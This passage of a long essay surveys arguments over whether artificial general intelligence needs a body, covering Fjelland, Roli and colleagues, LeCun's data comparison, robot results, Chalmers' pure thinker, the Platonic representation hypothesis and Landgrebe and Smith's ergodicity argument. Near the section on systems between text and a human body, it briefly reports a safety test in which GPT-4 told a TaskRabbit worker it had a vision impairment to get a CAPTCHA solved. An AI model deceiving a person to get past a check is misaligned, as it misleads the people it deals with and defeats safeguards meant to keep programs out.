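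Fjelland illustrates this with a story by the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled and hard-working psychiatrist treats patients who have terrible nightmares or believe that people are watching them and want to hurt them, but they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and that the patients are prisoners. Fjelland argues that no amount of knowledge about brain chemistry would explain these patients to someone who didn't know they were in a concentration camp.

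That is true, but Fjelland gives his readers the missing context in one sentence. Hardly any of them have been in a concentration camp, and what they know about the camps comes mostly from books and films. The story shows that understanding people takes a lot of background knowledge, but not that a body is the only way to get it.

Fjelland also argues that computers can't deal with causes, because finding out whether A causes B requires changing A and seeing what happens to B. But his own examples show that people can often learn about causes without such an intervention. During a cholera epidemic in London, the physician John Snow compared households by their water supplier. Customers of a company that took its water from a polluted part of the Thames suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 households, compared with 37 among a rival's customers. Fjelland adds that Snow shut off a suspect pump, but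 the comparison alone was strong evidence that the water was the cause, and Snow hadn't chosen anyone's supplier. Researchers also found out that cigarettes cause lung cancer without making anyone smoke.

Most people who know about these causes have only read or heard about them. Somebody had to collect the evidence, but readers don't have to collect it again. Computers can also intervene in a limited way. A model that runs a program, changes one line and runs it again is doing a small experiment of the kind Fjelland describes.

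Several of Fjelland's examples are now out of date. In a 2008 contest, a judge asked a chatbot what was wrong with the sentence "The four capital cities of England are three, Manchester and Liverpool", and it could not give a meaningful answer. Fjelland asked Mitsuku, a program that had won the same contest five times, whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but when he asked why it was dumb, it replied, "Why do I exist?" Current chatbots handle such questions easily, and even Spiegel, who doubts that they understand the world, accepts that they pass Turing tests.

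Fjelland also took the heavy financial losses of DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, as a sign that its methods would not work outside games. Later in 2020, its program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins so well that two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. AlphaFold is a specialised system, so it doesn't count against his claim about general intelligence. Another of his examples, a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, was weak from the start. Its developers had deliberately chosen training pictures that would cause this mistake, to test a method for exposing it.

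His argument about IBM's Watson has held up better. After the program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promised a super-doctor and ended up with assistants for routine tasks. But Watson's failure is weak evidence about language models, which work differently.

Fjelland says the old chatbots failed because computers are not in the world. If that were the reason, more text and larger networks shouldn't have helped, since today's chatbots, like Mitsuku, never had a childhood. He could still say that they lack semantic understanding, but that wouldn't tell us what they can't do.

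### Uses that nobody can list

Roli and colleagues start from a different human skill, improvising with whatever is at hand. Screwdrivers are made for turning screws, but people also use them to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can be a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody could list every use, because the uses depend on people's goals and circumstances, which keep changing. Nor can we deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block is heavy enough to make a good paperweight doesn't tell us that its corners can crack a coconut.

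Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only make deductions from the categories its designers gave it. It can combine these in a vast number of ways, like a child with Lego bricks. But a child who also has scissors and sticky tape can make pieces the manufacturer never planned, and the researchers think no algorithm can do anything similar. Since general intelligence includes this kind of improvisation, they conclude that no system that runs on algorithms can be an AGI.

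"How Organisms Come to Know the World" argues that a robot body would not help AI reach general intelligence. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and its only tool is an engine block. If it moves around at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it can't tell that finding this out is useful and that pushing the block to the left is not, and it gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks.

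In their view, organisms can do better because they have to keep themselves alive. A cell constantly builds and repairs its own parts, so some things are good for it and others are bad, and this gives it goals. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes the same contrast between algorithms and living things, which can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

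One reply is that trained models do propose uses for objects that nobody listed for the models. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots had no list of permitted uses to choose from, and their ideas scored higher on average, although the best human ideas were as good or better. This isn't conclusive, since the internet has many suggestions for using a rope, and describing a use is easier than carrying it out.

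Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They admit that a trained network has no explicit list of categories, but point out that its designers still limit it implicitly by choosing the data and deciding what counts as success. In a language model, this limit is very loose. The designers decide which tokens it can produce, but those tokens are enough to write any use a person could describe. For example, "Crack the coconut on the corner of the engine block" is only a new combination of familiar words.

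They also grant that a program could find this use if it knew that the engine block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They say this wouldn't count as a discovery, because what the program knew already implied the answer. By that standard people rarely discover anything either, since a person who thinks of using the block probably relies on the same three facts.

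Roli and colleagues' remaining claim, that algorithms can't want anything, may well be true. They count choosing one's own goals as part of general intelligence, but a system could match people at every task while working only on goals that people gave it. They admit that if no test could distinguish a sophisticated imitation from a real organism, their argument might have no practical importance, but they answer that their theory explains more about living things. Even if it does, the imitation wouldn't necessarily be less capable.

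### More senses, or learning by acting?

Many current models handle pictures and sound as well as text. Spiegel thinks that adding movement to them as just another kind of data will fail, at least in the near term. Like LeCun, he is criticising present methods, not the idea of AGI.

He first doubts that language models know much about the physical world. Othello-GPT learned to track a board, but people can play Othello with pen and paper, which isn't true of physical tasks such as sweeping a floor. Even Othello-GPT seems to have used some rules that don't hold in every game, such as "if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves, then B4 is empty".

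The Gradient essay suggests that language models may deal with the real world in a similar way. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges and apples are. A model could avoid it by treating it as a grammatical mistake, if it had learned one rule for what "fridge" can go inside and another for "apple". This would take an enormous number of rules, but Spiegel thinks a model could learn them from enough text. His suggestion fits some failures, but it doesn't easily explain why, in the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, a single replacement inside a model changed its answers to several kinds of question about a country. Separate rules for separate words wouldn't be expected to change together.

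Spiegel also objects to the way developers combine the senses. They often train separate networks for text, pictures and actions, then connect them by translating everything into a shared set of numbers. But a picture can have many good captions, and a robot can carry out the same instruction with many different movements. The shared numbers leave out details that each network then fills in differently, so the system may not end up with one coherent concept of, say, a cup. He adds that such systems copy people's existing concepts instead of learning to form new ones.

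The essay proposes one perception system for text, pictures and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. This may be a better way to build a robot, but the essay gives little reason to think that a system without a body couldn't reason well about other things.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument for learning through the senses is a comparison of data. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is 11 hours a day. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and he allows one byte per second for each fibre:

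16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 eyes × 1,000,000 fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as the text used to train a large language model, which he puts at 10¹⁴ bytes and says would take a person 400,000 years to read. The two figures are consistent. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 44 million words a year, or 1.75 × 10¹³ words in 400,000 years, which works out to just under six bytes per word, including the space.

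LeCun used to claim a much bigger advantage for the child. In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the eyes send about 20 million bytes per second, ten times his current figure. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) repeats the older estimate that the child receives 50 times as much data as the largest language models.

| | Older figures | Current figures |
|---|---|---|
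| Bytes per second for each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes seen by the age of four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes of training text | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data divided by model's data | about 58 | about 1.2 |

The current rate seems more accurate. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second. That is 1.25 million bytes, or slightly more than one byte per fibre. So the child no longer has more data than the model, and LeCun now has to argue that the child's data is a better kind.

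The problem with comparing bytes is that some carry more information than others. At LeCun's rate, a baby who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes, about as many as 7,000 long novels contain, but there is far less to learn from the ceiling. Text is also very condensed, because writers have already chosen what they thought was worth saying.

According to Le, LeCun answers that redundancy is useful. A system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs the parts to be related, and in random noise they aren't. He is right, but a baby looking at a ceiling can easily predict what it will see and still learns very little. We can't judge how much there is to learn from data by its amount, whether the data is highly redundant or not redundant at all.

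Text may also leave out things people never bother to write down, such as exactly how a wet plate slips. This is a better argument for sensory data than one based on counting bytes, though it applies less to the many models that now learn from images and video. People born blind show that general intelligence doesn't require vision, but they do have touch, hearing and movement.

Children learn from far less language than language models do. Frank (2023) estimates that the models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. One possible explanation is that children learn words together with sights and sounds. Others are that children have some concepts before they learn the words for them, and that people talk with them and respond to what they say. We can't determine from LeCun's comparison how much each of these contributes.

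In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that most six-month-olds haven't worked out that unsupported objects fall. At around eight months, babies in high chairs systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch what happens, and by ten months they know that objects fall. A helium balloon then fascinates them because it breaks the rule. This example supports the idea that children learn by acting, which they can't do by watching a video, but a robot arm could drop toys too. In the same conversation, LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains.

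### What robots can do

Tests of robots in unfamiliar places are more direct evidence about physical skills. In June 2025, Meta researchers published V-JEPA 2, a model based on LeCun's ideas that learns to predict what will happen in a video without predicting every pixel (Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the paper's summary). The model first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the results of a robot's movements, and connected it to robot arms in two laboratories.

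The arms could pick up objects and put them where a picture showed they should go, although the model had no training data from those laboratories and no practice at the task. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% with new objects in new settings. This is impressive for a robot with so little training, but most people would succeed at moving a cup nearly every time. In another test, the model had to predict what people in kitchen videos would do next, and the right action was among its top five guesses only about 40% of the time.

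V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It was much smaller than the largest language models, so a bigger model might learn more from the same videos. Still, its results suggest that robots need something besides more video, perhaps a better way of learning or more experience of acting.

Also in 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that weren't in its training data. Robots with wheels and two arms did chores such as putting dishes in the sink and tidying a bedroom. The company found that once the training data covered about 100 different places, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. It also said the robots still made mistakes in deciding what to do next and in carrying it out.

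These results are more than a year old, so robots in late 2026 can do at least this much. LeCun thinks that not much has changed. In April 2026 he said that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Experiments with his own team's model show that this is an exaggeration. At a conference in Paris later that year, he said more specifically that there are no domestic robots and no Level 5 self-driving cars (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*).

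Level 5 means a car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but they don't qualify because they operate only in certain areas. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, so LeCun presumably means that no robot can do housework in general. If he were wrong, someone could easily point to a product that cooks, cleans and does the laundry in any ordinary home.

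Gamble gives two reasons for the slow progress. The first is a shortage of data. The best examples come from skilled operators who control robots remotely, but the number of robots and operators limits how much data a company can collect. Some companies record people instead. Generalist has about 500,000 hours of data from people wearing sensors during everyday tasks, but human hands don't move like a robot's gripper. The second reason is that skills often don't transfer between robots. A model trained on one arm usually needs a lot of adjustment before it can control another, whereas a person can pick up a pair of tongs and use them almost at once.

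If "all domains" includes manual work, as Spiegel thinks it should, these limits are the clearest evidence that AI systems don't yet match people. He says AGI must be able to do things like repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. But the limits don't show that a machine would need a human body or a living one. When an operator successfully demonstrates a task by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is clearly good enough for that task, but the robot lacks the operator's skill. Tasks that depend on a fine sense of touch, such as feeling for a lump under the skin, may need better hands as well.

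## Can a system be generally capable without a human-like body?

If a person can do housework by controlling a robot remotely, housework doesn't require a human body. Some people go further and hold that general intelligence needs no body at all. They accept that people learn through their senses and limbs. The strongest version of their view is that thinking and sensing are separate abilities, and that a machine can learn most of what bodies teach us from what people have written.

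### A mind that has never sensed anything

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues against the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. A counterexample would have to be what he calls a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or even form a mental image. Someone who lost every sense in an accident but could still think about what they remember wouldn't qualify, because they once could sense.

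The idea of a pure thinker, a being that can think but has no senses, goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. He imagined a man created fully grown and floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would know that he existed without knowing that he had a body. But the floating man isn't a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Helen Keller wasn't one either, because she could still touch, taste and smell after losing her sight and hearing as a small child. Chalmers knows of no real pure thinker, and he thinks a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think.

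So he argues only that a pure thinker is possible:

1. We can conceive of a system without senses that does arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes.
2. Whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible, unless there is something that rules it out.
3. Nothing we know of rules it out.
4. Therefore, a pure thinker is possible.

Chalmers focuses mostly on premise 3. Several theories of the mind tie thinking to the senses, the body or the environment, and he replies that each is plausible only as a claim about some thoughts. The concept "red" may well depend on seeing red, but it doesn't follow that the concept "two" depends on seeing anything. He also considers whether all human thinking has a hidden ingredient that requires senses. A machine without that ingredient would be doing what he calls "schminking" rather than thinking. He answers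 that schminking would be as good as thinking in many ways. It would be good enough for anyone who defines AGI by what a system can do.

This is a good reply to the claim that thought without senses is inherently impossible. It gives little guidance on how to build a system that thinks without senses, or on whether a system could learn to think that way from data. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are pure thinkers, or that they think at all.

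### What it could and couldn't think about

A pure thinker couldn't think about everything. Chalmers also considers a pure thinker that can read and write, which is closer to a language model:

| Subject | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, logic, its own existence | Yes | Yes |
| Whether something outside it causes its thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama, water | Only by description | Yes |
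| Red, loud, painful | Only in part | Only in part |
| How to ride a bicycle | Not fully | Not fully |

Language makes the biggest difference in the third row. People write "Obama" partly because of Obama himself, so a system that learns the name from them is connected to him through them, as most of us are connected to Julius Caesar through other people.

Red is harder to understand without senses. Philosophers often discuss Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably, but she doesn't know what red looks like. Chalmers thinks pure thinkers would be in her position about most of the world, able to know how things relate to each other but not what it is like to see or feel them.

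He also asks whether senses make a system better at tasks that don't involve them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams with and without its ability to process images, and the results were usually the same or very similar. He argues that, in principle, a powerful model should do equally well on questions posed in words whether it receives a picture as an image or as text containing the same information.

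The last condition is very demanding. An uncompressed colour photograph of a million pixels takes up three million bytes, about as much as the text of three long novels, and nobody writes descriptions that long. We would also expect pictures to help least in exams set in words. Still, Chalmers gives good reason to doubt that a system needs senses for mathematics, law or history, though no reason to think it could do manual work without them.

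### An alien, a brain in a vat and Stephen Hawking

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models are already AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces their reply to the objection that general intelligence needs a body. They argue that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence" and think the objection shows a bias in favour of humans that people apply only to AI. They write that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and also a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought this made him less intelligent.

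Two readers of the philosophy blog objected to the charge of bias. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body. The charge also seemed unfair to him because he thought that people who say intelligence needs a body usually mean it needs feedback from an environment, and that they are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Because that definition is centred on humans, they can't call it bias to include a human ability such as motor control.

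The three examples support different sides. The alien supports Chen and colleagues if we imagine that it never had a body, since most people would probably call it intelligent. Conner answers that intelligence and *general* intelligence may differ, but if the alien could discuss any subject as well as we can, it's hard to see what else he would require apart from physical skills. However, Chen and colleagues made the example up, so it shows how we would describe such an alien, not that one could exist.

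The brain in a vat is evidence that a system can be generally capable without a body only if the brain has always been in the vat. A brain removed from an adult has already learned what it can from having a body. If Chalmers is right about humans without senses, a brain that grew in the vat without any input would probably never think. If a computer feeds the brain signals that imitate a body's, the brain has a simulated body.

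Hawking's case supports the critics on learning, and Chen and colleagues on what counts as intelligence. He had an ordinary childhood before doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease when he was 21, and he could still see and hear after he could hardly move. So his life doesn't show that anyone could become a physicist without a body. But he couldn't do manual work for most of his adult life, and his intelligence was still general in the everyday sense. This is a good reason not to demand physical skill from a machine before calling it intelligent.

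Story's objection still applies to their definition. They could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, or that it is one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows. Either answer would be consistent, but it would be a choice about how to use the term "AGI", and people who choose differently aren't necessarily biased. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where the four developed their argument together, reports another of their examples. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, so general intelligence can't require every ability. That is true, but human ability is the standard for AGI, so lacking a human skill counts against a machine in a way that lacking an octopus skill doesn't.

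### What people born blind know about colour

One way to test how much language can teach is to ask people about something they have never sensed. In 2019 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and a colleague compared what 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people knew about the appearance of animals. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, among other tasks. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

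This was surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If the blind participants had simply remembered what others told them, they should have done best on colour. Their answers suggested that they had worked out an animal's appearance from other things they knew about it, such as what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

In a second study, from 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups reasoned about colour in the same way. They expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about invented objects.

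People can understand how colour works without ever seeing it, roughly as Chalmers expects. This counts against the claim that every sensory concept requires the matching sense, but it isn't evidence that a mind can do without a body, because the participants grew up touching, hearing and moving around. Language models lack that experience but have been trained on far more descriptions of colour than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

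### How much does a flower involve your legs?

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 features with human ratings from two earlier surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven features, such as how exciting or how easy to imagine something is, had no direct link to the senses. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the legs or the mouth.

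People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues asked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other:

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the successes on sensory and motor features were GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini had none.

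GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues think this helped. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 generally improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision. The correlation with human ratings of how much people experience things by sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For actions with the feet and legs, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

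This is only weak evidence that pictures supply something text lacks. OpenAI hasn't published how else the two models differ, as the earlier version acknowledges. Gemini also learned from images but didn't reach the human level on any of the six sensory features.

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. At first, ratings of how visual things are from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images, had almost no relation to people's (a correlation of −0.08). The researchers then trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words and used other words to test whether it judged the same words to be alike as people did, for example by putting "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses". Its agreement with people on this measure rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone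 raised its score on English words to 0.58.

This training gave the model no new senses, so a lack of senses can't be the only cause of its low scores. Perhaps it already had most of the information and needed to learn how people use the rating scale. However, a version that Wu and colleagues trained on questions and answers improved very little at giving ratings, which suggests that the training taught a particular task more than a general grasp of sensory experience.

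It's also unclear how much these ratings matter for ability. A florist who has lost her sense of smell can still say that people experience flowers by smelling them, and a model with perfect ratings might be unable to pick up a flower.

### Do text and pictures lead to the same place?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it may not matter much which kind of data a system learns from, because networks that learn from different data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, text and pictures would be different shadows of the same world.

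Their mathematical argument is about systems that learn which things occur together. Under certain conditions, such a system comes to treat two things a and b as similar to this degree, apart from a constant:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose lemons appear in one scene in 1,000 and yellow in one in 100. By chance they would appear together in one scene in 100,000. If they actually appear together in one in 10,000, the ratio is 10, and the similarity is its natural logarithm, about 2.3. If every event produced exactly one picture and exactly one piece of text, the frequencies and similarities would be the same in both. Huh and colleagues tried this with colours and found that patterns in text and patterns in the pixels of photographs both produced roughly the arrangement that people see, with similar colours close together.

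Real pictures and texts don't match one to one. As Huh and colleagues admit, words may not capture what it's like to watch a total eclipse, and it's hard to draw a belief in free speech. So they also measured how similar real models are, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model that had learned only from pictures found the 10 pictures most like each picture, and a language model found the 10 captions most like its caption. The score is the share of these neighbours that match:

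score = average of (number of shared neighbours / 10)

Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

Two later studies suggest that the agreement is real but rough. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike just because of their size. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that the pictures and captions no longer matched, and measured how much similarity remained by chance in 204 pairs of models. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the neighbour score.

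Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that high neighbour scores were too easy to get. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. With 15 million pictures, the score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

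The agreement between text and pictures didn't fall when it was measured over the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest 10. So the language and vision models both group cars with cars, but differ in which cars they place closest together. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, better results on reasoning tests no longer came with higher agreement with vision models.

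A third study, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), compares language models with each other. On its measure, untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from the way developers build them. But Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of measure is misleading without correction, so the comparison may exaggerate how alike the untrained models are.

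These results support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a system can learn the outlines of the visible world from text but not its details. They don't show that missing these details makes a system less capable. A model that groups cars by make can still answer questions about their poses if it also encodes that information. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models behaved alike despite internal differences.

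The largest gap for a theory about bodies is action. Huh and colleagues looked mainly at text and pictures, and they note that robotics has no standard way of representing the world yet. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says researchers have largely not explored whether models that predict the results of actions also converge.

### Between pure text and a human body

A machine can be something between a pure thinker and a copy of a person. It could have cameras and microphones but no limbs, or learn by acting in a simulated world. It could control a robot that looks nothing like a human, or be software that acts through computers and asks people for help.

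The previous section separated four claims about bodies. If one of these systems matched people at every task that isn't physical, it would refute some of them:

| System | Intelligence needs a human body or way of life | Intelligence needs some body | Learning needs sensory contact with the world | Only physical tasks need a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras without limbs | Refuted | Refuted | Not refuted | Not refuted |
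| Simulated world | Refuted, unless it simulates a human life | Refuted if the body must be living | Refuted if simulated senses don't count | Not refuted |
| Non-human robot | Refuted | Refuted if the body must be living | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| Software that learned only from text | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Not refuted |

A simulated world is the hardest to classify, because it's unclear whether a simulated body is a body. Spiegel, who wants AI to learn by acting in an environment, could accept one. Roli and colleagues couldn't, because nothing in a simulation has to keep itself alive. What a system learns there can carry over to reality. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, while varying things like friction and the size of the cube. The real hand solved the cube about 60% of the time from a moderate scramble and 20% from the hardest.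 (An ordinary program worked out which moves to make, so the hand had only learned how to make them.)

Cameras would help a system learn some things it can't learn from text, such as which side is left. They would also let researchers test LeCun's view against Spiegel's. If a system that only watched videos learned to reason about the physical world as well as people do, that would show that such reasoning doesn't require acting while learning.

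Chalmers is optimistic about adding a body later. He reports that language models' knowledge has been surprisingly easy to adapt to systems that control a body, with only brief extra training. Huh and colleagues mention a human parallel. Children who were born blind and then gained sight quickly learned to recognise by eye shapes that they knew by touch, though the researchers wouldn't expect them to do so immediately. But the robots in the previous section still make mistakes that few people would, so verbal knowledge of the world doesn't seem to give a robot much skill with its hands.

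Software that works through a computer can get the feedback Conner asked for even though it has no body. When it runs a program and reads the error message, it learns that its last step was wrong. It can also get people to act for it. In a safety test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model, with some help from the testers, got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

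Even so, software that hires a plumber hasn't shown that it can fix a tap. If it guided a novice through the repair, it would show that it knew how taps work, but the novice would still have to feel when a fitting was tight enough. Success by any of the four systems couldn't refute the claim that only physical tasks need a body, because something always has to move the spanner. The evidence against that claim would have to be a failure, such as a system that kept making the same mistakes in law or mathematics until someone gave it a body.

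## Does mathematics rule AGI out?

A proof that no computer could match people would rule out AGI, however capable future systems seemed. Mathematicians have already proved some limits on what computers can do. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve what is now called the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a program H could do this, a programmer could write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. It would stop if H predicted that it would run forever, and run forever if H predicted that it would stop. H would give the wrong answer for that program, so H can't exist. Several arguments against AGI are presented as having the same kind of mathematical support.

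### A gamble that is good on average

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and defended it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can describe, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. The human organism is a complex system, and they think intelligence depends on the whole organism.

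The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die 6,000 times and rolling 6,000 dice once both give an average of about 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability:

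average growth per round = (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

typical growth per round = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

The average across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $90. For players who start with $100, the two figures soon move apart:

| Rounds played | Average wealth | Typical player's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
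| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven is ahead. A few very lucky players have nearly all the money, so the average is little help in predicting how any one player will do.

Machine learning also relies on averages. Developers measure a system's average error on the examples they have, and they expect a similar error later if the later examples come from the same distribution. The argument against AGI then goes roughly as follows:

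1. People and their surroundings are complex systems, and complex systems are non-ergodic.
2. The situations a machine meets in use will therefore always include some that its training data didn't represent.
3. A low error in training guarantees nothing about those situations.
4. So nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, by learning or in any other way.
5. Computers can only carry out mathematical models, so no computer can have AGI.

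The gamble shows that non-ergodicity isn't enough to reach step 4. A two-line program models the gamble exactly, and anyone who wrote down the multipliers for a few hundred rounds could work out the rule. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple and say it doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because those lack such regular patterns. But then the lack of patterns would be what makes learning impossible, and they would have to show separately that the patterns are missing. Human behaviour has many patterns, and they grant that language models, which partially model a complex system, produce mostly correct syntax.

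### Networks that can approximate anything

One common reply to this argument uses the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and a team led by Kurt Hornik proved in 1989. They showed that a neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function (one without sudden jumps) to any desired accuracy on a bounded range of inputs, provided the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network should be able to produce it.

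Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. This is a good answer. Some sequence of letters is the best novel of the next century, but knowing that doesn't help anyone write it. Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem covers a bounded range of inputs, whereas the world keeps producing new ones, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas complex systems change. The last point is weaker, because the past can be part of the input. A language model's parameters stay the same during a conversation, but its reply to "Why?" depends on what was said before.

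A second reply comes from physics. The original Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, was about what a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The computer must be a quantum computer, because an ordinary one doesn't meet Deutsch's strict standard for simulating quantum systems. The brain is a physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate it.

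Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists and don't argue that the mind is non-physical. They object that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require its equations and the starting state of both its roughly 10²⁶ particles and everything around it. They also say that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment.

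The standard in this last objection is too high, because we call people intelligent without expecting them to predict everything around them. If engineers connected a perfect simulation of someone's brain to cameras and a body, it would respond to surprises as that person would.

The point about particles is right, since nobody is going to measure 10²⁶ of them, but it limits what the argument can prove. Landgrebe and Smith write that simulating a brain could be possible in principle even though nobody can obtain the models in practice. They are therefore claiming that nobody will ever find the right program, which leaves open whether one could exist. This still goes far beyond criticism of present methods, because it covers every method that anyone might invent. But it is weaker than the proof about the halting problem, which shows that a certain program can't exist at all.

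### Does a machine need a perfect model?

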